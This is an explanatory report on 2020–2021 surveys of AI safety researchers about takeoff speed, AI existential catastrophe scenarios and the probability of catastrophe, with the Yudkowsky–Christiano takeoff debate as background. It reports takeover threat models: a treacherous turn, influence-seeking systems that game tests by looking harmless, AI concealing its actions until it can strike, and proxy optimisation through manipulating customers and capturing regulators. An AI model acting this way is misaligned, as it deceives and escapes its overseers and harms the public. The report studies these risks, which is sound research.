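# Surveys of AI safety researchers on takeoff and catastrophe scenarios, 2020–2021

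## What were AI safety researchers disagreeing about by 2020?

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some work on the most extreme case, in which AI systems far more capable than people end human civilisation or take control of its future from people. In 2020 and 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked their colleagues which kinds of AI catastrophe seemed most likely, and Rob Bensinger asked how probable a very bad outcome was. The answers are hard to understand without the argument behind them, which had been running, mostly in blog posts, since at least 2008. Researchers disagreed about the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and about what was likely to go wrong during it.

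An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a future in which people survive but never regain any say over what happens. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), takes this definition from a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, the researcher Paul Christiano said that he didn't draw a sharp line between drastic and moderate losses, and instead thought about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that would be lost. He guessed that a failure of *alignment*, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people want from them, makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This measure treats a 10% chance of losing everything the same as a certain loss of one tenth, even though the certain loss carries no risk of extinction.

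A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, and the conditional probability that a single runaway system caused it, if one happens, at 30%. The researcher's probability that a single runaway system will cause an existential catastrophe is then 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. A colleague who puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 1% can give the same 30%, so you can't infer how worried researchers are from which catastrophe they think is most likely.

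### What "slow" can mean

People who argued about whether takeoff would be "slow" or "fast" often meant different things by those words. The most literal meaning is how long takeoff lasts in calendar time. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, used this meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

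"Slow" can also mean that AI progress has no sudden jumps, including around the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures jumps in years of ordinary progress. If the best chess programs had been gaining 20 rating points a year and a new one arrived 400 points above the last, that would be a twenty-year discontinuity.

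Researchers also disagreed about who would end up with power after a takeoff. One project might get far ahead of everyone else, or thousands of firms and governments might improve their systems at roughly the same pace, with none able to dictate terms to the rest.

These are separate questions. The economist Robin Hanson thought it implausible that one project could pull far ahead of the world, and people often classed him as "slow" for that reason, but he also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double every few months. Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* that somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she thought it less likely. The confusion has lasted. A later post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, points out that in a smooth takeoff AI starts speeding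 up AI research earlier, which can make the end point arrive sooner.

In 2018, Christiano tried to avoid this problem by defining takeoff speed only in terms of the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. (Similarly, in a slow takeoff an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.) An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, which the world economy has never reached.

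The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a toy example of how quickly AI could grow to most of the economy in a takeoff that Christiano's definition counts as slow. AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so world output is the sum of human and AI output. AI output triples every year, while human output grows by 3%. Four years before the two are equal, AI makes up a bit over 1% of the economy. World output then grows by about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in successive years, more than doubling over the four years, and doubles again in the fifth year alone. By then AI makes up three quarters of the economy. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. The economy has grown by roughly a quarter in the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

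Christiano focused on what the world would be like when the most powerful AI systems arrived. He expected very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, and to have already transformed the world by then. This scenario is better called *gradual takeoff*. In a *fast takeoff*, by contrast, the change is so abrupt that one system or project could gain a decisive lead before anyone else responds.

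Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to draw attention to fast takeoff, disliked using economic growth to measure it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a chat log in which he goes through Christiano's essay line by line, he says he expects growth to stay around 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. He thinks world output tends to stay on trend, and that regulators and bureaucracies keep new technology from changing it much, but that an AI strong enough to bypass them would break the trend entirely. He was happy to argue, on Christiano's terms, that no four-year doubling would come first, but his own prediction was that economic statistics would give no warning.

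### One system takes control

Yudkowsky's view goes back to *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a blog post about an AI that rewrites its own thinking. If an outside force of fixed strength improves something at a steady rate *m*, its ability after time *t* is *m·t*, which grows linearly. If the thing improves itself, and does so faster the better it gets, the rate of change depends on its current level *y*, so d*y*/d*t* = *m·y*, which gives exponential growth, *e*^(*mt*). The difference is like that between paying a fixed sum into bonds every year and reinvesting the interest. Yudkowsky expected a real self-improving system either to fizzle, because improvements stopped yielding further improvements, or to go "FOOM". He thought it unlikely that diminishing returns would fall in the narrow range needed to keep its progress between these extremes, on a human timescale.

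A commenter on the post objected that the equation has no keyhole in it, because the constant *m* can take any value and a small one gives growth as slow as a savings account's. That seems right about the equation, though Yudkowsky did not claim that any mathematics would predict the trajectory quantitatively. His other evidence was that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA. He took this as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold, where adding a last component makes the whole machine far more powerful.

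Bostrom's book gave the idea its fullest treatment. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, sets out the main steps of the argument. How fast a system's intelligence grows depends on the effort going into improving it, divided by how hard further improvement is. At some "crossover point" the system itself can do the improving, and growth may take off. A single project could then get far enough ahead to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were. Two further claims make this alarming. One is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The other is that most goals give a system reason to protect itself and acquire resources, so a machine with an innocuous-sounding aim could still come into conflict with everybody.

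The review also collects early doubts. Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it. Grace found little evidence that more funding reliably speeds up a technology, which weakens the case for an explosion at the crossover. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might limit intelligence. Bostrom himself did not rule out a slow takeoff.

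Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) shows how much of Bostrom's case depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Without one, it is hard to see how a single system could gain a decisive advantage over all others. People could also learn to align AI by trial and error on weaker systems. A "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, becomes less likely, because an earlier, clumsier system would have tried to deceive its operators and been caught.

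One important disagreement was whether weaker AI systems would be nearly as useful as the strongest ones. Christiano thought they would, since a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build and has most of the effect. He did not think the large gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans counted against this, because evolution had never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will select AI systems for it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky grants that there will always be some precursor but denies that this settles the question. He argues that no cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions. He also argues that a system able to conceal 95% of what it does has reason to wait, and to strike only once it can conceal everything. And if evolution could get from chimpanzee to human with rather few new genes, then small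 changes in design can sometimes make a system far more general, whatever evolution was selecting for. Neither had a decisive case, and informed people could agree with either.

### Failure without a leap

If takeoff is gradual, it is less obvious what the catastrophe would be. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) sets aside the "stereotyped image" of a malicious system that surprises its makers and seizes a decisive advantage, and describes two other scenarios.

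Christiano's first scenario, which he called "going out with a whimper", is about measurement. Machine learning makes trial and error vastly more powerful for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, but helps much less with goals that are hard to measure. Persuading someone is easier to optimise than helping them work out what is true, and reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. People therefore rely on proxies, which stop tracking the real goals as optimisation gets stronger. Companies deliver profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces deliver a sense of security by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. For a while people notice and fix the proxies, but the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to repair, and automated repairs also optimise for measurable targets. People really do get richer for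 part of this time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

The second story, "going out with a bang", is about systems that seek influence. Training searches over a huge number of policies and keeps whatever scores well. A policy that seeks influence for its own ends will score well, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to get influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such policies, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default. Testing for good behaviour may only select for the appearance of it. Early on, these systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Their incentives change once society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. A shock such as a war or a cyberattack then leads a few automated systems to stop behaving as intended, and the disturbance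 spreads to the rest.

This ending is sudden, although the takeoff before it is gradual and no single system is ever ahead of the world. Someone can therefore expect a gradual takeoff without expecting a gradual catastrophe. Christiano still thought takeoff speed mattered. He wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations move back towards the caricature, with the same basic problems playing out inside one laboratory.

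The replies showed that people read the two stories differently. Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's phrasing led readers to assume that no robot armies would seize control, though automated military force would presumably be part of the outcome. He cited a Vox article that read the measurement story as being about human irrelevance and the second as being about persuasive machines. Wei Dai doubted that any one story could account for most of the probability and offered several more, including AI propaganda that leaves everybody effectively insane and AI-run companies that merge until one system controls a whole economy. He also still found the stereotyped image quite plausible.

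Adamczewski raised a more basic objection. If AI systems become powerful gradually, why would people not fix their misalignment while the systems are still weak? Christiano's partial answer is that people who are good at stopping small failures may never get a medium-sized warning. One early reader of Adamczewski's piece added that a misaligned system can be useful enough to keep running even after everyone has noticed the flaw. Adamczewski was also unsure whether Christiano and Grace would call harms of this kind "existential". Other people had stopped basing their arguments for AI risk on misalignment and worried instead about deliberate misuse of AI, wars between great powers that AI makes more likely, or competition that slowly erodes human values.

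Fast and slow takeoffs call for different work. If one system may leap ahead without warning, researchers need the technical solution beforehand, and it matters enormously who builds that system and how careful they are. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that a sensible builder could then do everything right without lobbying any government. The slower the takeoff, the more sense it makes to build the capacity to guide governments and companies through the arrival of many new technologies. Christiano's two stories also call for different work. Someone worried about proxies would want ways for people to judge AI work whose quality is hard to measure, while someone worried about influence-seekers would want tests that such a system cannot game and a society less dependent on machines that could all fail together.

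### Why nobody knew what the field thought

Outsiders knew this debate mainly through a few prolific writers. Most of the arguments above come from Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson and Grace, and how much each of them wrote did not necessarily reflect how many of the researchers who published little agreed with them. Much of the argument was never published. Grace wrote in 2018 that the evidence on sudden progress "often seems to live in personal conversations", and that the debate had changed few minds. When Adamczewski's piece appeared the following year, a commenter guessed that people had already discussed it at length in a private Google document, and wondered whether there was any point in replying in public.

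Adamczewski complained that he could not tell which arguments motivated the people working in the field. He asked them to say, since the answer bears on which safety work is worth doing. Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a related point in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He supported the growth of AI safety, but thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given the careers and millions of dollars that people had staked on them. The published record would have looked about the same whether the newer gradual stories had displaced Bostrom's in researchers' minds or only in blog posts.

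Two earlier surveys had touched on the subject. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, which asked participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%, tied with molecular nanotechnology weapons for the highest of any listed risk. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%. The median for superintelligent AI killing at least a billion people was also 5%, while the medians for nuclear war were 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. Dividing medians does not give exact conditional probabilities, but these suggest participants thought an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone, and that a nuclear war on that scale probably would not. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating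 the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The participants were also not AI safety researchers. The Oxford Martin School's page for the conference, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), describes scholars from many disciplines discussing topics from supernovae to pandemics.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the second, much larger survey in 2016 and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to the 1,634 researchers they could contact who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Several questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that its long-run effect would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction, and a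 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching it. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more likely wrong than right.

The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues built AI, but few of them worked on its dangers. They were shown an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. About 70% agreed that it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, which someone who had made a career of it would be unlikely to say. The questions would also have been a poor fit for safety researchers. The "extremely bad" option covers every way for things to go wrong, from one runaway system to a war. The two-year question covers only the period after machines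 beat people at every task. Most of what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about happens before then, so either of them could have answered with a high number.

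## Which catastrophe scenarios did researchers find likely?

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked a more detailed question of people who had thought about AI risk for themselves. Most alternatives to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios existed only as blog posts that nobody had developed in detail or submitted for review, and they could no longer tell which scenarios experts believed. They wanted to know because analysing a scenario properly takes a long time and there are many to choose from. They also thought that prominent researchers influence what the rest of the field believes, so the full range of these researchers' views should be public.

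The survey ran online in August 2020, and 75 of the 135 people invited responded (56%). A short version of the results appeared in June 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where AI safety researchers debate. Bensinger wrote in a comment under his own *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) that the 2020 survey was meant only for people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI.

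The invited researchers came from at least a dozen organisations, along with some independent researchers whom these groups recommended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Mila in Montreal mostly do technical work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and the Partnership on AI mostly work on policy. The Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk and AI Impacts have broader interests, and Open Philanthropy makes grants. OpenAI and DeepMind, which were building some of the most advanced AI at the time, were not on the list of organisations.

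### The five scenarios

Respondents were asked to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to estimate the conditional probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios". The definition of the catastrophe had no time limit, so a war in 2035 and a machine takeover in 2300 would both count.

Clarke and colleagues described the five scenarios roughly as follows:

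- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future ends up containing very little of what people value.
- Part 2 of "What failure looks like": training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
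- Part 1 of "What failure looks like": AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future. Cases that fit either of the scenarios above don't count.
- War: people fight a war that AI has made worse, and it causes the catastrophe. The immediate cause is what humans deliberately do, with nuclear weapons for instance, but there would have been no catastrophe without the developments in AI.
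- Misuse: one or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, other than in a war that AI brought about.

The survey covered these five scenarios because people had discussed them the most. The first three are about AI systems that take control of the future against people's wishes, and the last two are about what people do to each other. The survey team later regretted the label "Superintelligence" because Bostrom's book of that name describes many scenarios, though they thought most readers remember this one. The phrase "some influence" in the third scenario sounds mild, but respondents had already assumed that the outcome was an existential catastrophe, so the loss of influence had to be drastic.

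Clarke and colleagues asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. They also asked them to rate their certainty in their answers from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as one would be about a fair die).

### What the medians hide

No scenario won. The medians for the five were almost the same, and "other" was somewhat higher.

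| Scenario | Median | Mean | Average distance from the mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 10–12.5% | 16% | 13 points | 15 points (5% to 20%) |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | 10–12.5% | 16% | 9–18 points | 15–31 points |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | 10–12.5% | 18% | 9–18 points | 15–31 points |
| War | 10–12.5% | 15–18% | 9–18 points | 15–31 points |
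| Misuse | 10–12.5% | 15–18% | 9–18 points | 15–31 points |
| Other | 20% | 25% | 9–18 points | 15–31 points |

Except for the middle-half figures for "Superintelligence", the ranges here run from the lowest to the highest value across several scenarios, because Clarke and colleagues published only those two values. The separate means for the first three scenarios come from the full results, which they shared only on request.

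The five scenarios had similar medians, which could mean that researchers thought them about equally likely or that researchers had strong, conflicting opinions. Suppose three people divide 100% among three scenarios, and answer (80, 10, 10), (10, 80, 10) and (10, 10, 80). Each scenario gets 80% from one person and 10% from the other two, so every median is 10%, even though each person is confident about what will happen.

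The means don't help much here, because every mean in this example is 33, as it would be if all three people had no idea and answered (33, 33, 33). The spread is more useful. The average distance between an answer and the mean is 31 points in the example with the three confident people, and zero when nobody has any idea.

There are already signs of this problem in the survey's summary figures. The six medians add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%, although the scenarios and "other" are supposed to cover everything. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems take control, whereas the medians for those three add up to 37.5% at most. Half of the respondents must therefore have given at least one of the three about 17% or more, well above its median. (The six means add up to slightly more than 100%. This is probably because people skipped scenarios,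 so that each mean comes from a different set of respondents.)

Hardly any respondents gave each of the six options about 17%, as someone with no idea which was right would. Almost all (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, 89% did so for at least two, and 64% for at least three. If a respondent's answers add up to 100%, giving three options 10% or less each leaves at least 70% for the other three. Most (77%) gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and 51% did so for at least two.

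These people must have disagreed about which scenarios to dismiss, because every median is at least 10%, meaning that at least half of the people who gave an estimate for each scenario put it at 10% or more. At least one person also put each scenario at 70% or higher. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the respondents gave 5% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more.

Clarke and colleagues compare the respondents' disagreement with an extreme case in which they split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. The mean for every option would then be one sixth. One camp would be five sixths away from that mean and the other five would be one sixth away, giving an average distance of about 28 points. The actual distances were 9 to 18 points, about a third to two thirds of that, so the respondents disagreed a good deal but were far from totally polarised.

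The researchers also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 out of 6. This is compatible with the many lopsided answers, since someone can think one scenario five times as likely as another and still expect to change their mind after an afternoon's discussion. Rohin Shah, who summarised the survey for his Alignment Newsletter in a comment on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, also noted that individual researchers were "opinionated" and did not just spread their probability evenly, although the scenarios came out roughly equal overall.

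Some of the apparent disagreement may be noise. People this unsure might give different numbers a week later, and nobody asked them twice. One respondent to the 2020 survey, commenting under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, thought it natural for probability estimates to fluctuate from one attempt to the next. Random fluctuation could easily turn a 10% into a 15%, but it is a less plausible explanation for why one person says 5% and another 70%.

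### Were there camps?

Although researchers disagreed widely, they did not seem to fall into distinct groups, such as people who worry about machines and people who worry about governments. When Bensinger asked under the forum post whether there were strong correlations between the scenarios that respondents found likely, Clarke replied with a table of coefficients and said there were only weak correlations, between some of the scenarios.

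This is weak evidence against distinct camps. Probabilities that must add up to 100% tend to be negatively correlated, because a high number for one scenario leaves less for the rest. With six options that vary equally, the average correlation is −0.2 even if there are no camps. Clarke also pointed out that the correlations might have been stronger if respondents had not skipped the scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour. A person who had only considered one type of catastrophe would leave the others blank and contribute nothing to the correlation.

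People in government and policy were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, while technical people were slightly more concerned about failing to solve hard optimisation problems, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the unpublished paper in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021). Alexander found the graphs hard to read, but guessed that the gap was something like 10% against 15%. A gap of about 5 points is small next to the 9 to 18 points by which the average respondent differed from the mean, so most of the disagreement must have been between people in the same line of work. The gap also doesn't show that the work shaped their opinions, since people worried about war have a good reason to go into policy.

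Alexander was surprised that respondents didn't rate war and misuse as more likely than the other scenarios. He argued that people could use AI to kill everyone before the stranger scenarios begin, even if all the speculation about superintelligence is right. This is a reasonable argument about which disaster comes first. But a respondent could answer that most wars are not existential catastrophes in the survey's sense, because they leave survivors who can rebuild, while a hostile machine that had taken over the world would prevent people from rebuilding.

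Clarke and colleagues also asked how people's views had changed, and 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance. Clarke and colleagues warned against reading too much into this, because someone might have come to think that another catastrophe is likely to happen first without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. They also noted that almost all of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, which means that people who joined the field earlier would have had few alternatives to "Superintelligence". Since the probabilities are conditional on a catastrophe, people who hear about a new scenario and find it at all likely have to lower the probability they give to the old ones.

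### What people meant by "other"

"Other" had the highest median, at 20%. It includes every scenario outside the five, and a category that broad should usually be rated more likely than a single scenario. Still, the result shows that many respondents did not think the well-known scenarios covered the possibilities. Clarke and colleagues wrote that some respondents described what they had in mind, and that most of these scenarios had no public write-up.

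Samuel Martin later got access to all of the descriptions and used them in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report on catastrophes that don't involve a hostile AI takeover. Martin identifies mostly undramatic themes. Some respondents described societies made fragile by automating their critical infrastructure, with systems failing when they interacted. Some described a slow erosion of values, institutions and human abilities. Others worried about AI systems that do what people specified but cause harm nobody foresaw, or about something like a bureaucracy run by AI without human oversight. Still others feared that AI would make the world so stable that a very bad social order could never change.

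Martin wrote fictional short stories to make these ideas concrete, but they aren't evidence of how likely respondents thought similar events were. In one story, hackers backed by a rogue state release an adaptive computer virus against an enemy's financial system. It spreads through a worldwide network of AI services into banking, health care and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. In another, Western governments introduce mass surveillance to stop terrorists and rogue AI, and the emergency measures become permanent.

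Martin rated slow decay as very plausible but was not convinced that it would be existential. He saw no clear path from it to extinction or a permanent loss of potential, except where dangerous weapons spread to large numbers of people. He thought war was the biggest threat of those he considered. He says his scores came from intuition, as did the respondents' probabilities. His doubt affects how to interpret "other", because respondents were supposed to assume that an existential catastrophe had happened, and some may have been thinking instead of AI making the world considerably worse.

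At least a few respondents described their "other" scenario as a variation on "Superintelligence" or on one of Christiano's two stories. The total probability on AI systems taking control is therefore somewhat higher than the half that the three listed scenarios received.

### Did everyone answer the same question?

Clarke's *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021) is a frank account of what went wrong. Before sending out the survey, the three had improved the questions through about ten calls, each with a tester who filled in the survey while thinking aloud. Testers were good at spotting problems but bad at solving them. One would suggest a change and the next would suggest reversing it, as happened with whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive.

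The scenarios were only partly mutually exclusive. Misuse excludes wars that AI brought about, and part 1 of "What failure looks like" excludes the two scenarios listed above it. But in part 2, Christiano's second story, a war can be the shock that makes influence-seeking systems stop behaving as intended. A respondent who expected this could have chosen either war or part 2, depending on what they considered the immediate cause. Several respondents complained about the overlap, and Clarke agreed with them.

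Clarke also suspected that even respondents who were happy with the categories may have disagreed about which details had to be true for a scenario to count. For example, if one respondent took "a single AI system" literally and another included a thousand copies of one system, they could give "Superintelligence" very different probabilities while expecting the same future. Clarke called failures like this "silent" because whoever runs the survey averages the answers without knowing that anything is wrong. Some of the disagreement in the results is probably of this kind, but the published figures don't show how much.

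In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader of the LessWrong copy found this ambiguous, because it technically includes catastrophes in which AI played no part. For example, if nobody has built AGI by 2050 and a nuclear war destroys civilisation that year, the war counts as a catastrophe due to AI if a well-aligned AGI would have prevented it. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. Daniel Filan, who had taken the survey, remembered being unsure whether to count them.

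Another reader thought this was a bad mistake because it combines the dangers of using too much AI and too little, which have opposite remedies. One author replied that in both cases people could have avoided the disaster by making different decisions about AI, and that the survey covered only what goes wrong, not what to do.

The critic is right that the combined category doesn't help much in choosing a remedy. It is probably less of a problem for comparing the scenarios. The survey's description of war requires that AI developments were necessary for the catastrophe, so a war that had nothing to do with AI fits only under "other". Respondents who counted such cases would have raised the figure for "other" and left the order of the five scenarios much the same.

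The rule about skipping unfamiliar scenarios may have had a larger effect. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke warns that people who have thought about a scenario at length are likely to take it more seriously. If so, leaving out everyone who had spent less than an hour thinking about a scenario would raise its average, especially for the scenarios that the fewest people had studied.

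Clarke also regretted that they had not preregistered the survey, which means recording the hypotheses and methods before seeing the data. They had mostly hoped that something interesting would emerge from the answers. They had to write up their conclusions twice because readers of the first version said the conclusions were flawed. A survey specialist from the research group Rethink Priorities replied that researchers often don't preregister exploratory work. The omission matters little for the main result, because simple percentages show that respondents disagreed.

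With hindsight, Clarke would have asked more open questions and seriously considered interviews, where you can check that the other person understands a scenario as you do. The specialist warned that open questions are much more work for respondents. People who find them tedious skip questions or give up, so the remaining answers come from unusually patient people.

### What people concluded from it

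Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers should spend more time working out how likely the different scenarios are and looking for new ones. "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the others, yet respondents found it no more likely. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the disagreement over how likely the scenarios are might instead mean these questions are hard to settle, since people had already tried and failed, but they argued that nobody had tried very hard.

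The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" spanned 15 points, the narrowest range of the six scenarios, so typical respondents agreed most closely on the scenario that people had discussed longest. But the average distance from the mean was 13 points, which is not unusually small, because a few people still gave the scenario very high probabilities.

Some readers used the medians in ways that the answers don't support. Michael Aird added all six medians to a public database of existential risk estimates, where someone who looks up a single number won't see how widely the answers varied. Martin added up the medians for war, misuse and "other" and reported that they covered around 40% of the probability. But the medians for the remaining three scenarios add up to less than 40%, so all six total only about 75%. The means for war, misuse and "other" add up to about 50%.

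Maxime Riché tried to use the results to decide what people should work on. He matched each scenario with a field that could make it less likely, and estimated that improving cooperation was only half as important as solving the hard version of the alignment problem. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields don't correspond neatly to scenarios. Better cooperation, for example, could prevent both a war and a careless race to build dangerous AI. Riché replied that uncertainty is no reason to ignore the estimates unless someone has better ones, and that the takeover scenarios don't overlap much with war and misuse. Both points are reasonable, but they don't address Clarke's last objection. If cooperation also prevents takeovers, its importance depends on how much it helps with each scenario, and nobody had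 asked the respondents about that.

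## How likely did researchers think a catastrophe was?

Researchers' probabilities for the five scenarios all assumed that a catastrophe had happened. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked how likely one was. He decided to ask after an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he had criticised an analysis that gave a low probability to one class of AI risk scenarios.

In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* (2021), Bensinger reported sending the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Open Philanthropy passed it on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work before. About 117 people received it and 44 (38%) answered. The 117 is a rough figure, partly because the contact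 at OpenAI posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members and guessed how many of them fitted the description.

### What Bensinger asked

In both questions, he asked how likely it was that "the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have ...", without setting a deadline. The *research question* was about this happening "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The *misalignment question* was about it happening because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

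Bensinger set a very high standard for "enough" research. He asked respondents to compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that put a huge effort into technical safety. He suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers, well managed and working together for 200 years of subjective time, long before anyone builds AGI. (The time is subjective because he pictured the researchers as brains emulated on computers.) Someone who thinks AI could easily go wrong even after all that work should give a lower answer to the research question than to the misalignment question. Bensinger asked both in case the answers differed.

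They did, though not by much. The median was 20% for the research question and 30% for the misalignment question.

| Respondents | Number | Research question, mean / median | Misalignment question, mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 44 | 30% / 20% | 40% / 30% |
| Named MIRI as their employer | 5 | 70% / 80% | 80% / 70% |
| Named another organisation | 22 | 19% / 10% | 28% / 26% |
| Named no organisation | 17 | about 33% (mean, worked out from the other rows) | 45% / 35% |

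The five respondents from MIRI were far more pessimistic than the rest, but excluding them from the 44 would only lower the means to about 25% and 35%. Some of the people who named no organisation may also have worked at MIRI. The respondents from OpenAI gave a mean of 21% and a median of 26% on the misalignment question, and nobody said they worked at DeepMind.

Answers varied widely. One respondent answered 1.9% and 2% to the two questions, and another answered 98% and 96%. The first respondent thought there was a 94% chance that people would build AGI, so the low answers came from expecting it to go well. Five respondents, four of them at FHI, answered 10% or very close to it for both questions.

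Technical researchers may have been more worried than people who worked on strategy or governance, but there were too few answers to tell. Bensinger looked at the 19 technical and strategy researchers who said they worked at MIRI, FHI, CHAI or OpenAI. Eleven of them (58%) answered the research question with a probability above 10%, including 10 of the 15 technical researchers and one of the four strategy researchers.

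He made this calculation to check his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at these organisations and DeepMind would assign a probability of more than 10% to a very similar claim. He attributed the miss at least partly to changes in the field since 2017, and said it also cast some doubt on the original prediction. But the result depends a lot on whether you count people who answered exactly 10%, as at least two of the technical researchers did. Counting them raises the share to at least 13 of 19 (68%) overall, and to at least 12 of 15 among technical researchers, which matches the 80% he predicted.

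Bensinger held back the results for about six days so that readers could predict them. Five of the six who guessed the median answer to the research question guessed too low, giving a number below 20%. Sam Clarke, who had helped run the survey on scenarios, guessed 5% for both questions. Michael Aird, who had spent a year collecting estimates of this kind, guessed 6% for the research question. He expected a mean of 40% from MIRI and 7% from everyone else, but the actual means for people who named an employer were 70% and 19%. Since even these two were so far off, outsiders probably could not have worked out from blog posts how worried researchers were.

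### What respondents wrote

Many respondents said their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, or might change with more thought. Several also found the questions ambiguous. In the more useful comments, respondents explained why their two answers differed.

The usual reason was that good research doesn't help if nobody applies it. A respondent who gave 10% and 12% wrote that the people who build AGI might not do what the research says. Another, who gave 26% and 66%, added that safety measures might always make AI somewhat less capable, so that competition leads to disaster anyway, and that alignment might be impossible. A respondent who gave 20% and 90% thought that technical research was necessary but was only one of many things that needed a major effort.

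A few people gave a higher number for the research question than for the other one. One, who answered 73% and 70%, thought that AI causes some existential risks that have technical solutions but are unrelated to alignment. Another, who answered 10% and 5%, thought that a research effort on that scale might also fix coordination failures between people, including the kind that lead to nuclear war.

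One respondent, who gave 25% and 30%, argued that the two answers should be close together. They reasoned that a civilisation willing to stop everything for a giant research project would also accept slower and less competitive AI, which would itself remove most of the risk. Part of the difference between the two worlds therefore comes from people's patience, but the question is framed as if all of it came from research.

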